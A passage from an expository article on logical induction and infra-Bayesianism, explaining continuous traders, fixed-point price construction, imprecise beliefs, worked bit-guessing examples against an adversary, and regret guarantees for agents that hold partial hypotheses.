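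With a threshold of 50 cents, the truth values of these statements form a diagonal sequence for the inductor, in which a bit is 1 whenever the price of "the next bit is 1" is below 50 cents. The inductor is computable and its prices are fractions, so a program can compute this sequence exactly by running the inductor. The inductor's forecasts tend to one half instead of to the correct bits, so it does not predict the sequence. The price of the statement about day n moves to $1 or to zero, matching the correct bit, only after the forecast has been made.

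The diagonal argument therefore still applies. Logical induction achieves a form of calibration on such statements rather than exact prediction. The guarantee also covers only efficient traders. A trader with enough time to compute the day's prices in advance would know whether each statement was true.

### Why traders must respond continuously

The table shows a jump at 80 cents. A trader that could buy one share at any price below 80 cents and sell one share at any other price would profit every day, whatever the price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A trader may buy a full share below 79 cents, half a share at 79.5 cents and none at 80, but it may not switch suddenly from buying to selling. In effect, traders can read prices only with limited precision, as in the continuous tests of calibration.

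With one statement, there is a price at which the trader cannot gain, for the same reason as in defensive forecasting. When there are many statements, the orders for each may depend on all the prices, so the construction uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unchanged. The map used here raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1.

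Suppose a trader buys 10 × (0.8 − x) shares when the price is x dollars, where a negative number means selling. At 75 cents it buys half a share, so the adjusted price is $1. At 85 cents it sells half a share, so the adjusted price is 35 cents. Only a price of 80 cents stays the same. For the trader that switches suddenly, the adjusted price is $1 from any starting price below 80 cents and zero from any starting price from 80 cents to $1, so no price stays the same.

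At a fixed point, a trader can buy only at a price of $1 and sell only at a price of zero, so neither trade can make a profit. A program approximates such prices by trying fractions one after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gains then never exceed $1.

The market must also be protected against all efficient traders at once. A program cannot list the total predictors, but it can list the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cancelling the day's trade whenever a program exceeds its limit. The construction makes versions of each trader with different budgets, stops each version from losing more than its budget, and combines all the versions into a single trader, with weights that shrink along the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could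 too. The construction sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains almost nothing, and therefore no efficient trader can exploit the market.

This works in principle, but it is very slow. No program can calculate how long it takes for the price of a provable statement to come within a given distance of $1 and stay there. If a program could, we could use it to decide whether any statement is provable, by searching in parallel for a proof and for a day on which the price is too low for a provable statement. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement tends to a limit below $1. But no program can decide which statements are provable in a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

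Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't choose actions, so when it can only assign probabilities to an opponent's behaviour, an agent still needs another way to decide how to respond.

### Hypotheses that describe part of a world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, an approach that starts from decision-making, in a series of online posts in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for every observation, so a hypothesis about a world that contains the agent must describe everything in that world that affects what the agent sees. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave much of the world unspecified.

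*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines an *imprecise belief* as a set of distributions that is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members). The expected value of a reward under such a belief is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives. An agent that maximises this value chooses the action with the highest guaranteed expected reward.

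In one example, an agent guesses the bits of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and an opponent chooses the odd-numbered bits to make the agent guess wrong. The opponent may be more powerful than the agent, so the agent may have no hypothesis that predicts the odd bits. But the agent can consider the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. This set is easy to describe even though it includes distributions that no program can compute.

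The agent guesses 0 on even places and always earns 1. On odd places, an opponent that can foresee the guess can make every guess wrong, so the agent earns an average of 1/2 per bit over the whole sequence. If the agent can toss a coin that the opponent cannot see, the best it can guarantee is to get half of the odd bits right on average, as in matching pennies. Its average over all bits is then (1 + 1/2)/2, or 3/4.

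The contrary program poses the same problem without the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that allows every possible output, then guess in the way that gives the best guaranteed chance of being right. That chance is 0 if the program can compute the guess in advance, and 1/2 if the agent guesses by flipping a coin the program can't see. The hypothesis gives no single probability for the next bit, so the program has no forecast to contradict.

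### Where an ordinary Bayesian would go wrong

An ordinary mixture can do well on the same sequence. Suppose it gives weight 1/1024 to the hypothesis "even bits are 0 and odd bits are fair coin flips", and each odd bit is the one to which the mixture assigns the lower probability. The hypothesis loses one bit at each odd place and nothing at even places. The mixture's total loss can exceed this by at most 10 bits. Since the mixture loses at least one bit at each odd place, it can lose at most 10 bits over all the even places, and so makes at most ten wrong guesses there.

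The argument requires the opponent to cause the mixture high loss on every odd bit. If the opponent lets the mixture predict many odd bits well, the mixture can make wrong forecasts of even bits and still satisfy the regret bound, because the bound limits only the total loss over all bits.

The difference is larger when the agent has to act on its beliefs. Suppose it may skip any odd bit and receive 0.4 instead of guessing. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as fair coin flips expects 0.5 from a guess, so it never skips. If the opponent foresees its guesses, the Bayesian earns nothing on the odd bits and averages 0.5 per bit. An infra-Bayesian agent that knows its guesses can be foreseen values a guess at 0, so it skips every odd bit and averages 0.7. If it can flip a coin that the opponent can't see, a random guess is worth 0.5, so it guesses and averages 0.75.

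The Bayesian could avoid the loss by including a hypothesis that the bits depend on its guesses. Infra-Bayesianism lets a predictor be careful without specifying what that dependence is.

### What the learner can guarantee

An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn which of several partial hypotheses are true. A hypothesis is true if the actual environment is one of the possibilities it allows, so several can be true at once. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* defines the agent's *regret* against a hypothesis as the reward that the best strategy for that hypothesis would guarantee minus the reward that the agent earns. If the regret against every true hypothesis grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the best guarantee that any of them offers.

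Suppose the agent has a hidden coin and considers these hypotheses about the sequence:

| Hypothesis | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|
| Any bits are possible | 0.5 |
| Every fourth bit is 0 | 0.625 |
| Every even bit is 0 | 0.75 |
| Every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1 | 1 |

If the opponent controls the odd bits, the first three hypotheses are true, and the agent's average reward must approach at least 0.75. If the odd bits are all 1, the last hypothesis is also true, and the average must approach 1. The agent can therefore be cautious and still benefit from a harmless environment, provided that one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment harmless.

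This requirement is weaker than Bayesian realizability because, although some hypothesis on the list must be true, it need not describe the whole environment. Including the hypothesis "any bits are possible" meets the requirement trivially, since it is always true, but it guarantees very little. The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the agent's true hypotheses describe of what matters for its reward.

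*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies the same idea in a simpler setting, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In the usual random version, each option has a fixed but unknown distribution of outcomes, but here each has an unknown set of distributions. In one special case, the paper's bound on total regret over N rounds grows like D²√N, apart from logarithmic factors, where D is a measure of the problem's dimension. Earlier work had achieved D√N for that case. For D = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 0.1 and 0.01 per round.

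The paper's bounds hold on average, not with high probability, and the algorithm must know the number of rounds in advance. The paper also leaves open when such an algorithm can run efficiently. This matters for an agent inside its world, because the action with the best guarantee may be hard to find even when the set of distributions is easy to describe.

Brittany Gelb published two introductions to infra-Bayesianism in 2025, one on the shortcomings of ordinary Bayesianism and the other on sets of distributions and how an agent can learn with them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional agents that learn from rewards. It reports that the infra-Bayesian agents do better in the worst case, which is what they are designed for. This does not imply that they would also do better on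 average.

Planning for the worst case can lower an agent's score when nobody is working against it. Suppose the odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9, independently of each other and of the agent's guesses. If the agent's most detailed true hypothesis is "every even bit is 0", it may keep tossing its coin and score only 0.5 on average on each odd bit, when always guessing 1 would score 0.9. Someone would have to think of the hypothesis "each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.8, whatever happened before" and add it to the list. That would raise the guarantee for odd bits to 0.8 without requiring the agent to know the exact probability.
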